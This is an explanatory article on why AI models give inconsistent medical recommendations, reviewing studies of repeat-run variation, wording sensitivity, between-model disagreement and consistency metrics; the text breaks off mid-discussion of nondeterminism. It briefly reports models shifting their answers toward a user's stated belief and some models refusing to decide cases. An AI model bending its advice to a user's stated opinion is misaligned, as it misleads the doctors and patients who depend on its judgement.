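# Why AI systems give inconsistent recommendations, and how far the inconsistency can be explained

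## What counts as an inconsistent recommendation?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is inconsistent when its recommendation changes even though nothing that matters to the decision has changed. People also use the word more loosely for a system that handles one kind of case well and a closely related kind badly. Either can happen wherever people ask software for advice, including in law, lending and medicine. Medicine is a good field for studying the problem because wrong advice can injure someone and because researchers have known for decades how to measure agreement between doctors. Most of the research is about how often the advice changes for no good reason, and whether anyone can explain the changes well enough to know which advice to distrust.

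Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 66 and has a three-centimetre tumour in the head of the pancreas. It touches a large vein, and the scans show no spread. Her doctor gives an AI system the case and asks whether she should have surgery straight away or chemotherapy first. This is a realistic use, since *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* put treatment decisions for cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas to several models, more than once each.

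How the system reaches its recommendation depends on its type. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. The model takes in Mrs. Hale's case as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. After the words "I would recommend", the token for "chemotherapy" might have a probability of 0.6 and the token for "surgery" 0.4. A single draw can then determine which treatment the rest of the answer supports. An operator can make the software always pick the most probable token, which is called deterministic decoding. This removes a major source of variation, but not all of them.

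Developers train a classifier on many past cases with known outcomes, and it then computes a score for each new case, say 0.71 in favour of surgery. A fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, turns the score into a recommendation, and the same input gives the same score each time. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared a classifier that looks for blocked heart arteries with two LLMs. They submitted each heart recording once to the classifier, reasoning that its output is deterministic, and five times to each LLM, in separate sessions. A classifier can still be inconsistent in other ways. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to opposite recommendations, and cropping the same image slightly differently could move a patient's score across the cut-off.

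### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose Mrs. Hale's doctor submits the same text to an LLM five times, and it recommends chemotherapy three times and surgery twice. This is repeat-run variation, in which one model gives different answers to an identical input. Neither the facts about Mrs. Hale nor the wording can explain the variation, since both stayed the same.

Suppose the doctor now rewrites "A 66-year-old woman with a tumour in the head of the pancreas" as "pancreatic head mass, female, 66", without changing any clinical facts. If the recommendation changes, the model shows wording sensitivity, which means it gives different answers to inputs that differ in phrasing but not in relevant content. Measuring this takes some care because a rewording can also change the meaning, and an LLM might have changed its answer even without the rewording.

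Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with both difficulties in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had an LLM paraphrase questions about facts and mathematics, and used a filter to discard near-copies. An LLM judge then checked that each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a separate model checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 pairs and reached 92 to 98% agreement, so a few of the changed answers may have been reasonable responses to a changed question. The team also ran the models with deterministic decoding so that random token choices would not affect the answers.

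Their results also show why an average is a poor guide to wording sensitivity. GPT-3.5, now an old model, got 52.3% of one set of factual questions right in the original wording, and 52.7% when the team took the majority result over all the wordings of each question. Yet the majority result differed from the original result on 16% of the questions, and on 31% the different wordings did not all earn the same grade. The two averages were close because the model gained about as many questions through rewording as it lost.

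Repeat-run variation and wording sensitivity can also differ greatly in size. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot at work and score its progress on an instruction. Scores from ten identical calls for each of 300 examples had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with a standard deviation of 0.52 across rewordings of the instruction. A tester who only repeats the same prompt can therefore miss most of the instability, though the ratio may be quite different for medical advice.

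If Mrs. Hale's tumour were instead in the lower end of the bile duct, which runs through the head of the pancreas, the surgeon would perform much the same operation, but the disease would be different. A model may do well on pancreatic tumours and badly on bile-duct tumours. This is cross-domain unevenness, which means good performance in one field and poor performance in a closely related one. A single altered case cannot establish it. A tester needs a fair number of cases of each disease, with known right answers, and has to find a gap between the two success rates.

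Some writers call the same thing jaggedness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) applies the word to systems that reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but fail at some seemingly simple tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses it more broadly, for tasks that look similar to the user but where a small change in wording or context makes the difference between an excellent answer and a confident mistake.

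Lastly, Mrs. Hale's daughter pastes the doctor's text into another company's model and gets the opposite advice. This is between-model disagreement, in which different models give different answers to the same input. Each model may be consistent on its own, so researchers have to repeat the question within each model to measure how much of the disagreement lies between them. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* gave each model the same hospital case five times.

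### Inconsistency, error and justified difference

A tester can observe repeat-run variation, wording sensitivity and between-model disagreement without knowing the right answer, but not cross-domain unevenness, which is by definition a pattern of errors. A consistent model can still be wrong, as when it recommends surgery for Mrs. Hale on every run and surgery is the wrong choice. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* measured the stability of its models over five runs separately from their agreement with human experts.

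If a question has one right answer, inconsistency implies some error, since two conflicting answers cannot both be right. But many medical decisions have no single right answer. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* uses hospital cases on which practice varies from doctor to doctor, so a changed recommendation need not be a mistake. Inconsistency can still be a problem in such cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's automated assistant that approves a refund request on three attempts and refuses it on two. Even if the airline's policy allowed either decision, customers with the same claim would be treated differently by accident. In Mrs. Hale's case, it might help the doctor to know that surgery and chemotherapy are both defensible, but a doctor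 who asks once sees only one of them recommended.

A model can also be inconsistent by giving the same recommendation for two cases that differ in a relevant respect. If the doctor adds that Mrs. Hale has severe heart failure and might not survive a long operation, a model that recommended surgery should change its answer. That change would be a justified difference. A new recommendation may be correct for the same reason when the case is edited to place her tumour in the bile duct.

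Deciding which details of a case are relevant is a medical judgement that statistics can't settle. Mrs. Hale's name is irrelevant, but her kidney function matters because it affects which drugs she can take. Her distance from the hospital is also relevant, though less obviously, because chemotherapy requires many visits. Every measured rate of inconsistency depends on someone's decision about such details. If a study treats a relevant detail as irrelevant, it will count recommendations that rightly change with that detail as inconsistent.

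### Bias, variance and the consistency score

Once there is a right answer, a tester can divide a system's error into a part that repeats from run to run, the bias, and a part that changes from run to run, the variance. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let p be the share of runs on which the system gets a given question right. The average squared distance from a perfect score of 1 is then

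error = bias² + variance = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

The bias is the distance between the system's average result, p, and 1. The variance is the scatter of individual results around p. Statisticians traditionally apply this formula to a training method by training a model many times and measuring how the copies differ. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one fixed model and repeats its runs. This suits a doctor better, since the doctor has only one model to consult. In the paper's multiple-choice tests, the worked examples before the question also change, so the measured variance includes some effect of the prompt as well as variation between repeated runs.

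The variance share, which Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence", is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means that every error would recur on the next run, while a value of 1 means that all of the error comes from variance and none from bias.

The outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues leaves the size of the error aside and asks only whether the results repeat. It is the average, over all tasks, of

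(2p − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a right-or-wrong result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the system is right half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two invented systems show what the measures detect. Each chooses between surgery and chemotherapy on a long list of questions. System A is right with probability 0.8 on every question. Its average result is 0.2 below 1, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its total error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The variance share is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8, and the consistency score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. System B is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the other 20%. Its error is also 0.20, but its answers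 don't change between runs, so its variance share is 0 and its consistency score is 1.

Both systems are 80% accurate, but they need to be used differently. If the doctor asks System A each question five times and follows the majority, the advice will be right about 94% of the time, provided that the runs are independent. All five answers will agree on only about a third of the questions, but when they do, they are right 99.9% of the time. On the other questions, the doctor can treat the disagreement as a warning. Asking System B five times doesn't help, because it gives the same answer each time, and that answer is still right 80% of the time.

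These measures can mislead in three ways. A handful of runs makes a system look more consistent than it is. With five runs per question, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, the formula would give System A about 0.49 on average, while the true value is 0.36. The variance share also depends on how the tester splits the error. Hägele and colleagues describe alternative splits, including one for right-or-wrong scoring in which bias is zero whenever the system's most frequent answer is right. Under that split, all of System A's error would count as variance, so shares from studies that use different splits are not comparable. Finally, because the consistency score registers only success or failure, a model that switches between two wrong treatments gets a perfect score.

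Many medical studies therefore compare the recommendations themselves, usually with Fleiss' kappa. To calculate it, researchers take the share of pairs of answers that agree, subtract the share expected to agree by chance given how common each answer is, and divide by the largest possible difference. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. To test an LLM, researchers treat each run as a separate doctor rating the same patients.

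Kappa can be calculated without knowing the right answer, so it can be used for disputed cases, but it depends on the mix of patients. If surgery is right for half of them and chemotherapy for the other half, System A has a kappa of 0.36, the same as its consistency score. If chemotherapy is right for nine patients in ten, the same system's kappa drops to about 0.17, because two runs would agree more often by chance. A difference in kappa between two hospitals may therefore reflect a difference in their patients.

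### Repeatable and predictable

System B's perfect consistency score doesn't indicate which 20% of questions it gets wrong. Suppose they are exactly the questions about patients with kidney disease. A doctor who learns this can use System B for everyone else and be right every time. These errors have a discernible pattern, which means that a user can state and apply a simple rule to identify the cases where the system is likely to be wrong.

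System C is also always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so its error is 0.20, its variance share 0 and its consistency score 1. But its errors follow no rule that a user could state. It is right about Mrs. Hale, wrong about a woman of 67 with a nearly identical scan, and right again about the next patient. Neither age, diagnosis nor kidney function predicts which cases it gets wrong. System C is therefore repeatable but not predictable, and none of the measures so far distinguishes it from System B.

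Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system which succeeds on a fixed set of tasks is far more manageable than one which succeeds unpredictably at the same rate. This is plainly true of System B but doubtful for System C, because nobody can identify the fixed set of tasks on which System C succeeds. Elsewhere they write of failures on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks", which is closer to the condition that matters. In one respect, System C is even harder to use safely than System A. Five matching answers from System A are nearly proof that the advice is right, whereas five from System C are no better evidence than one, although they may well reassure the doctor.

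Gans separates the same two properties in an economic model of how people adopt AI. In the model, performance varies between neighbouring tasks, and users may or may not be able to see where it is good. Users who can see this benefit from the system even in fields where someone who knows only its average quality would do better not to use it. Suppose a hospital requires advice that is right at least 95% of the time. The average accuracy of both System B and System C is below that. System B meets the requirement if the hospital doesn't use it for kidney patients, but the hospital has no similar way to make System C meet it.

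Besides a rule, a confidence attached to each recommendation could warn a doctor. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability by testing whether users can tell from the confidence when to expect failure. Part of the test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. If System C attached a confidence of 80% to every recommendation, its calibration would be perfect, but the doctor would learn nothing specific to Mrs. Hale. To be useful to the doctor, the confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues call this property discrimination and measure it separately.

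System C's errors do have a cause. The same input always gives the same output, so the values inside the network determine which patients it will get wrong, and a full record of the computation would be a kind of rule. For a large network, that record could contain billions of multiplications, far too many for a doctor to work through at a bedside. A simpler rule may still exist, even if a search has failed to find one. For example, System C may go wrong whenever the scan report exceeds a certain length, and nobody may have thought to sort the cases by length.

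## How often does medical advice from AI change when the patient does not?

When researchers give a model the same medical case several times, some models never change their advice, and others are no more consistent than a coin toss. In a test on 107 real cancer cases, two answers from the same model to the same case conflicted 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Rewording the question or adding irrelevant detail usually causes further changes.

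Newer versions have since replaced nearly every model in these tests, so the exact rates may not hold for the models doctors use today. The most recent models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many results come from much older systems such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### The same case, asked again

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (October 2025) used four invented hospital cases, each ending in a yes-or-no decision. One decision was whether to give a blood transfusion to a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen just below the usual threshold. Another was whether a woman should restart her blood thinner before going home, after doctors had sealed her bleeding ulcer. The other two were whether to discharge a pneumonia patient who was ready to leave except for a slightly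 worse kidney test, and whether to give a high-risk patient a substitute blood thinner around a procedure. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave each case to six models through their public websites, using five new sessions per model. Five were general-purpose models (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, xAI's Grok 3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-o1), and the sixth, OpenEvidence, is a specialised medical system.

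Six models each answered four cases five times, giving 24 combinations of model and case. All five answers matched in 12 combinations, one answer differed in six, and the answers split three to two in the other six. A three-to-two split was scored as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is the lowest possible score because five yes-or-no answers cannot split more evenly. The published scores imply that two answers from the same model to the same case have a 75% chance of agreeing across all the combinations. The chance is 100% for OpenEvidence and 45% for Grok 3, which is close to the 50% expected from coin flips, although the Grok 3 figure is based on only 20 answers.

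Some of the steadiest answers had flaws. In all five runs, Gemini recommended keeping the pneumonia patient in hospital, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in doing so. OpenEvidence always recommended restarting the blood thinner, but its answers were the only ones that left out the patient's risk of stroke. No model described the case it was given as a judgement call.

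The researchers chose these four cases because practice varies on them, so the rate applies only to hard questions. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (September 2026) tested four models on cases closer to a hospital's normal workload, using 107 real cases of liver, bile-duct and pancreatic cancer that specialists at a South Korean hospital discussed between September 2024 and August 2025. Each model received a written summary of what the specialists knew before their meeting and had to choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. Each model answered four times per case, each time in a new session on the consumer website, between November 2025 and May 2026.

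| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Pairs of answers that agreed | Fleiss' kappa | First answer matched the specialists | Most frequent answer matched the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 0.737 | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 0.535 | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 0.572 | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 0.430 | 72.9% | 69.3% |

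Gemini 3 Pro was the most stable model on every measure. The order of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on the measure, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply that two GPT-5.2 answers would agree by chance about 45% of the time, compared with 39% for Claude, whose answers were spread more evenly over the five options. Claude therefore has a higher kappa, although the two models' raw agreement is nearly the same.

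The last two columns matter more to anyone choosing a model. When judged by first answers, GPT-4o agreed best with the specialists and Claude worst, by a wide margin. A hospital that tested each model once per case would therefore have picked GPT-4o, even though it was the least stable of the four. When judged by each model's most frequent answer, Gemini comes first and Claude gains almost 18 percentage points, but this comparison leaves out between five and ten cases per model in which no single answer was most frequent.

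Claude's first answers matched the specialists in 48.6% of cases, while its other three rounds averaged about 63%. If all four rounds were independent draws from the same model, a gap of this size, more than three standard errors, would be unlikely. Something other than chance may have changed between the first round and the later ones, but the researchers did not log exact dates, so it's hard to say what.

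None of the agreement figures is as good as it looks, because the specialists chose chemotherapy first in 77 of the 107 cases (72.0%). A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would never contradict itself and would match the specialists in those 77 cases, one fewer than GPT-4o's best score.

The way the answers are coded also affects what counts as a change. The researchers classified each plan by its first treatment, so "chemotherapy, then surgery" counts as chemotherapy and conflicts with "surgery now", even though both plans include an operation. The conflict is real for Mrs. Hale, because her doctor is asking which treatment should come first. For another patient, the same rule might overstate the difference between two answers.

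Models were more consistent on questions of medical ethics. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas, with a median length of 18 words, and asked five models to answer each one yes or no three times. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small, older Llama-3-8B gave the same answer all three times on every dilemma. GPT-5 did so on 95% of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%.

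Models agreed with each other less often than with their own repeated answers. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared each model's majority answer and found that pairs of models agreed 79.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Llama-3-8B accounted for a good part of the disagreement, endorsing the proposed action in 16.7% of its answers, while the other four models did so in 39% to 44%. Claude refused to answer one dilemma on all three attempts. The researchers defined no right answers, so a model that always gave the same answer could still have judged badly.

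The models' reported confidence did not indicate which of them answered consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest median confidence, 0.95, but changed its answer on six of the 60 dilemmas, while Claude reported the lowest, 0.75, and changed none. The researchers had asked the models how confident they were that an answer was correct, not how likely they were to repeat it, but a doctor might easily take the number to mean both.

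Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, also set the temperature to 0, but found some models much less consistent. They asked nine models, ten times each, whether each of 80 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve should have open surgery or a new valve threaded in through a blood vessel. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and near 0 for none. With the original hospital reports as input, the models' scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.0. GPT-3.5 gave opposite recommendations for the same healthy 72-year-old woman, while GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave consistent answers.

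PaLM 2 repeated its recommendations, but that didn't make them trustworthy. It recommended the threaded valve for a low-risk man of 56 on the grounds that he was severely frail and had had heart surgery before, neither of which was true. Nearly all the models tended to recommend the threaded valve when given the original reports. Every model in this test is now out of date, including the newest, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and several were small or old even when the paper appeared.

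Published consistency rates can differ widely, even among studies of tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patient cases. In one, Liao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the cases of 362 breast-cancer patients, and only 32% of its responses were fully consistent across identical queries. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent. Both models are from earlier generations, and the contrast can't be attributed to the models alone because the studies covered different diseases.

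In the same review, only nine of the 31 studies repeated an identical query, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. The other 22 studies reported how often a model agreed with specialists without checking whether it would agree again if asked the same question. Given how Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed between its first answer and its most frequent one, some of those agreement rates could be much too high or too low.

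### New wording and irrelevant detail

In *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 conference paper, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues separated the effect of wording from variation between repeated runs. They asked each model the original question more than once, counted how often its advice changed, and reported only the extra changes that appeared when they altered the text.

The researchers used questions from 61 invented cancer patients to their doctors and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways: changing the patient's gender or removing it, making the tone uncertain or colourful, adding exclamation marks, typing errors or stray spaces, and putting the whole text into lower or upper case. Four models answered: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all since superseded. The researchers reduced each answer to three yes-or-no points: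 whether the patient can manage at home, should see a clinician, and needs a test or other resource.

All nine alterations made the advice on managing at home less stable. It changed about 7 percentage points more often on average, with increases of 5 points for upper case, 7 for typing errors and 13 for colourful language. The increases were smaller for advice on seeing a clinician and on tests, at about 3 points each. The changes weren't evenly balanced, and the models wrongly advised patients to stay at home, when clinicians thought they needed more care, about 4 points more often. After the researchers inserted stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

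Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy on these messages, even though the models' advice changed. Similarly, when Faghih and colleagues reworded factual questions, gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. But in a second test by Gourabathina and colleagues, which used 1,333 exam-style cases in formats that included simulated conversations, the alterations lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by about 7 percentage points.

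The figures should be treated with some caution because a small model, Llama-3-8B, both wrote the versions with a new tone or gender and classified the advice in the answers. The researchers checked its work by hand, but in the cancer set the colourful versions averaged 132 words against 115 for the originals, so they may have added content as well as changing the tone. Some of the details treated as irrelevant may also matter medically. In one example message, a 55-year-old woman asks when an irregular heartbeat calls for a drug to prevent strokes. Doctors have long made that decision using a risk score that gives women an extra point, so different advice for a man could be justified.

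Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about careless typing. The study tested three language models on texts altered with typing errors, words that sound alike ("decease" for "disease") and deleted words. In 151 of 270 test conditions, performance fell by less than 5% or improved, including 38 in which it improved. In 15 conditions, it fell to less than half its original level. Deleting words did the most harm, which makes sense, since it can remove information.

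This evidence of stability is weaker than it first appears, because none of the tasks asked for a treatment recommendation. The models judged the mood of a social-media post, named the type of disease a research abstract deals with, and answered questions about a medical note. Joshi also compared average scores, which can stay level while many individual answers change. On the other hand, the heaviest setting for typing errors affected 50% of the characters, far more than a hurried doctor would mistype. A model that remains even somewhat stable under those conditions can probably cope with ordinary typos.

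Exam questions can show how consistency relates to accuracy. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, took 600 questions from three medical question sets and wrote each in five ways: as in the original, in formal language, in plain language, with the bare question only, and with an instruction to answer as a practising doctor. Five small, older models answered them at temperature 0. Models of this size can run on an ordinary computer, so a clinic without a good internet connection might choose them.

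Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on the 200 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, giving the same answer to all five wordings of 63.5% of the questions. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini did so for only 19.5%, partly because about one in ten of its responses contained no usable answer. Yet Phi-3 Mini was more accurate, getting 48% of the questions right compared with Gemma 2's 40%.

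Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its unanimous answers were right 39% of the time, almost exactly its accuracy on the whole set. A user who rephrased a question four times and got the same answer each time would have learned almost nothing about whether to believe it. On these questions, Gemma 2 behaved like the System C described earlier, not System A.

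Hariprasad also warns against telling a model to play a doctor. Phi-3 Mini got 26.5% of the licensing questions right with that instruction and 48.0% with the question alone. But on one of the three question sets, Meta's Llama 3.2 did better in the role of a doctor than with any other wording, getting 65.0% right. This contradicts the paper's claim that such instructions hurt every model on every set. A developer would have to test the instruction on the particular model.

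Patients' real questions are messier than exam questions. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to list possible diagnoses for questions that patients had written to an online medical service. They then used software to rewrite each question as a neutral medical description, keeping the clinical content but removing the patient's manner of writing. The neutral versions produced shorter lists with a larger share of plausible diagnoses, but the lists left out more of the likely diagnoses and more of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss.

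So the rewording pushed the answers in a particular direction, making them better in one respect and worse in another. Li and colleagues do not call either version better. A worried patient might prefer the longer list, while a busy doctor might prefer the shorter one, which is more like what doctors in the comparison wrote. The test's main weakness is that other language models drew up the reference lists of plausible, likely and dangerous diagnoses, with limited checking by clinicians.

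In a pilot study with the older GPT-4.1-mini, the same team compared several kinds of change to exam questions about diagnosis. Removing symptoms or test results lowered accuracy, as it should. Adding a sentence that expressed urgency and anxiety, or switching from "the patient" to "I", had smaller but measurable effects. The model's responses also shifted systematically when the user stated a belief that contradicted its usual answer. If Mrs. Hale's doctor writes "I'm inclined to operate", that could influence the recommendation as much as a finding in the scan.

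### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from how consistency is counted. Suppose a model chooses between two treatments and gives its preferred answer on 90% of runs, independently each time. For the same case, two runs will agree 82% of the time, but three runs will all agree only 73% of the time, five runs 59% and ten runs 35%. The 32% for ChatGPT, which counts responses that were fully consistent, therefore cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's 67.8%, which counts pairs.

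Measured inconsistency also depends on the range of permitted answers. A yes-or-no question gives a model only one way to contradict itself, and two random answers will agree half the time. Five treatment options leave more room for conflict, and free text leaves even more. Closed questions can also hide differences that a patient would notice. In the inpatient study, the models that advised against restarting the blood thinner before discharge recommended waiting anywhere from 4 to 14 days. The researchers counted these as the same recommendation, and they also treated "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as equal.

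Giving a model answer options also makes it look more capable. When Li and colleagues hid the options from GPT-4.1-mini, its accuracy on licensing-exam questions fell by 22.2%. A doctor who types in a case has no list of options to offer, so multiple-choice tests probably overstate how accurate a model is when doctors use it.

Disputed cases should produce more changes in advice than clear ones, because the model's probabilities for the competing treatments are likely to be closer together. According to the inpatient study, this is a likely reason its models changed their answers more often than those in earlier tests, most of which had used questions with a clear right answer. The rates also differed among the study's four cases. Four of the six models gave the same answer every time for the pneumonia patient, but only two did for the transfusion case.

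How researchers access the model may matter just as much. Consumer websites do not let users set the temperature, and the provider can change the underlying system without users seeing it. For GPT-5.2, the website chose which of two variants of the model answered each question and did not show users its choice. A programming interface, which software developers use, usually gives more control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested both ways. It never changed its answer on the ethics dilemmas, with a temperature of 0, but on the consumer site, two of its answers to the same cancer case conflicted 26% of the time.

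The website may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks also differed. The ethics dilemmas were a few words long and called for a yes or a no, while the cancer cases came with scan reports, blood results and five options. No test here changed only the interface. Setting the temperature to 0 does not by itself guarantee consistent answers, since DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on nine of 60 dilemmas at that setting. For a doctor who uses the consumer site, the figures from consumer sites are the relevant ones, whatever causes them.

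In the best-controlled comparison, Roeschl and colleagues gave the models the records of the same 80 heart patients twice, once as original reports and once as short summaries that doctors had prepared by hand. With the summaries, the models tended to answer more reliably and refuse to decide less often, and they agreed more with the hospital's specialists. With the original reports, GPT-3.5 failed to choose a treatment in up to 54% of cases. However, preparing the summaries is most of the work, and a simple flowchart based on the treatment guidelines, applied to those summaries, agreed with the specialists about as well as the best models did.

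Newer models may be more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. On the same cancer cases, GPT-5.2 changed its answer less often than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro did so less often than either. However, Llama-3-8B, among the oldest and smallest models tested on the ethics dilemmas, was one of the two that never changed their answers. It may have been consistent only because it nearly always answered no.

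### Would doctors be any more consistent?

Doctors also disagree with one another, and a doctor who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions. If the models change their advice no more often than doctors do, a rate of 25% would be less alarming than it sounds. But disagreement between doctors should be compared with between-model disagreement, and one doctor's change of mind with repeat-run variation. Frequent disagreement between surgeons is therefore not a fair excuse for a model that contradicts itself.

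The tests described so far do not provide either comparison. The inpatient study selected cases on which doctors are known to vary but did not ask any doctors to decide them. In the cancer study, one team of specialists made one decision per patient, and the heart patients each had one decision from a single hospital. Nobody gave the same files to a second team, or to the first team again months later, so there is no human figure to compare with the 12.8% or the 30.2%.

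Some evidence suggests that the human figure would not be zero. The cancer researchers cite earlier work in which several specialist teams reviewed the same pancreatic cancer cases and differed markedly on whether a tumour was operable and how to treat it. Records from the researchers' own hospital show that its specialists had high confidence in their decision in 88 of the 107 cases, moderate confidence in 12 and low confidence in seven. All four models disagreed with the specialists more often when that confidence was low, although seven cases are too few to say by how much.

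The missing figure also affects how to read the models' agreement with specialists. Gemini 3 Pro's most frequent answer matched the South Korean team in 74.5% of cases. The published data don't show whether a second team of specialists would match the first in 75% of cases, which would mean the model agrees with the team about as often as other specialists do, or in 95%, which would put the model far behind them.

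A fair test would give doctors and models the same written files and the same list of treatments. Each doctor would see some of the files again after enough time to forget them, perhaps with the names and dates changed. Models need no delay if their memory features are off, because each new session then starts without any memory of the last. The researchers could then calculate the same kappa for both. They would also need to let the doctors ask for missing information, as many would before recommending anything in a case like Mrs. Hale's.

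## Why does the same question get different answers?

An AI system can change its advice for at least four reasons. The software may pick words partly by chance, the arithmetic inside the model may round differently from one run to the next, or the provider may have switched to another model. The user may also have phrased the question differently, which is the only one of the four that a doctor using the system can see.

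### Chance in the choice of words

For every token that could come next, an LLM computes a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all tokens. T is the temperature, and a higher value makes the choice more random.

Suppose a model has written "For Mrs. Hale, I would recommend" and gives "surgery" a score of 2.0, "chemotherapy" a score of 1.6, and every other token far lower scores. At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.6) is 4.95, so the probability of "surgery" is 7.39 / 12.34, or about 60%. At temperature 0.5, the formula divides both scores by 0.5, which doubles the gap between them and raises the probability to 69%.

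| Temperature | Chance of "surgery" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest score.

Only the gap between the scores matters. If "surgery" led by 4.0 instead of 0.4, the model would choose it 98% of the time even at temperature 1. So at the same temperature, a model can give the same advice on nearly every run in a clear case but split almost evenly in a close one.

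In practice, a recommendation rarely depends on a single draw. Many models write out some reasoning first, and an early word can influence everything after it. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with the tumour's contact with the vein or with the absence of spread. If it begins with the vein, it recommends chemotherapy 90% of the time, and if it begins with the absence of spread, it recommends surgery 90% of the time. Overall, the recommendations split evenly, but each answer is likely to read as a well-argued case for one treatment. The doctor cannot tell from one answer that an early draw mostly decided it.

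Developers accept this randomness because it is useful. A person who asks for ten ideas wants ten different ones, and Rabanser and colleagues note that a model may need a temperature above 0 to reach its best accuracy. Random choices can also be repeated. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities produce the same choice. However, a doctor using a consumer website usually cannot set the seed or the temperature.

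### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The same question often gets different answers even when random choice is switched off, because computers round numbers as they add them.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,230, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can also change their results, and an LLM adds up a huge number of values for every token.

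This doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical questions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that a common explanation is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, AI chips do many calculations at once, and the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. In one demonstration, however, a chip multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. The routines an LLM normally uses to produce text avoid the kind of addition in which finishing order matters.

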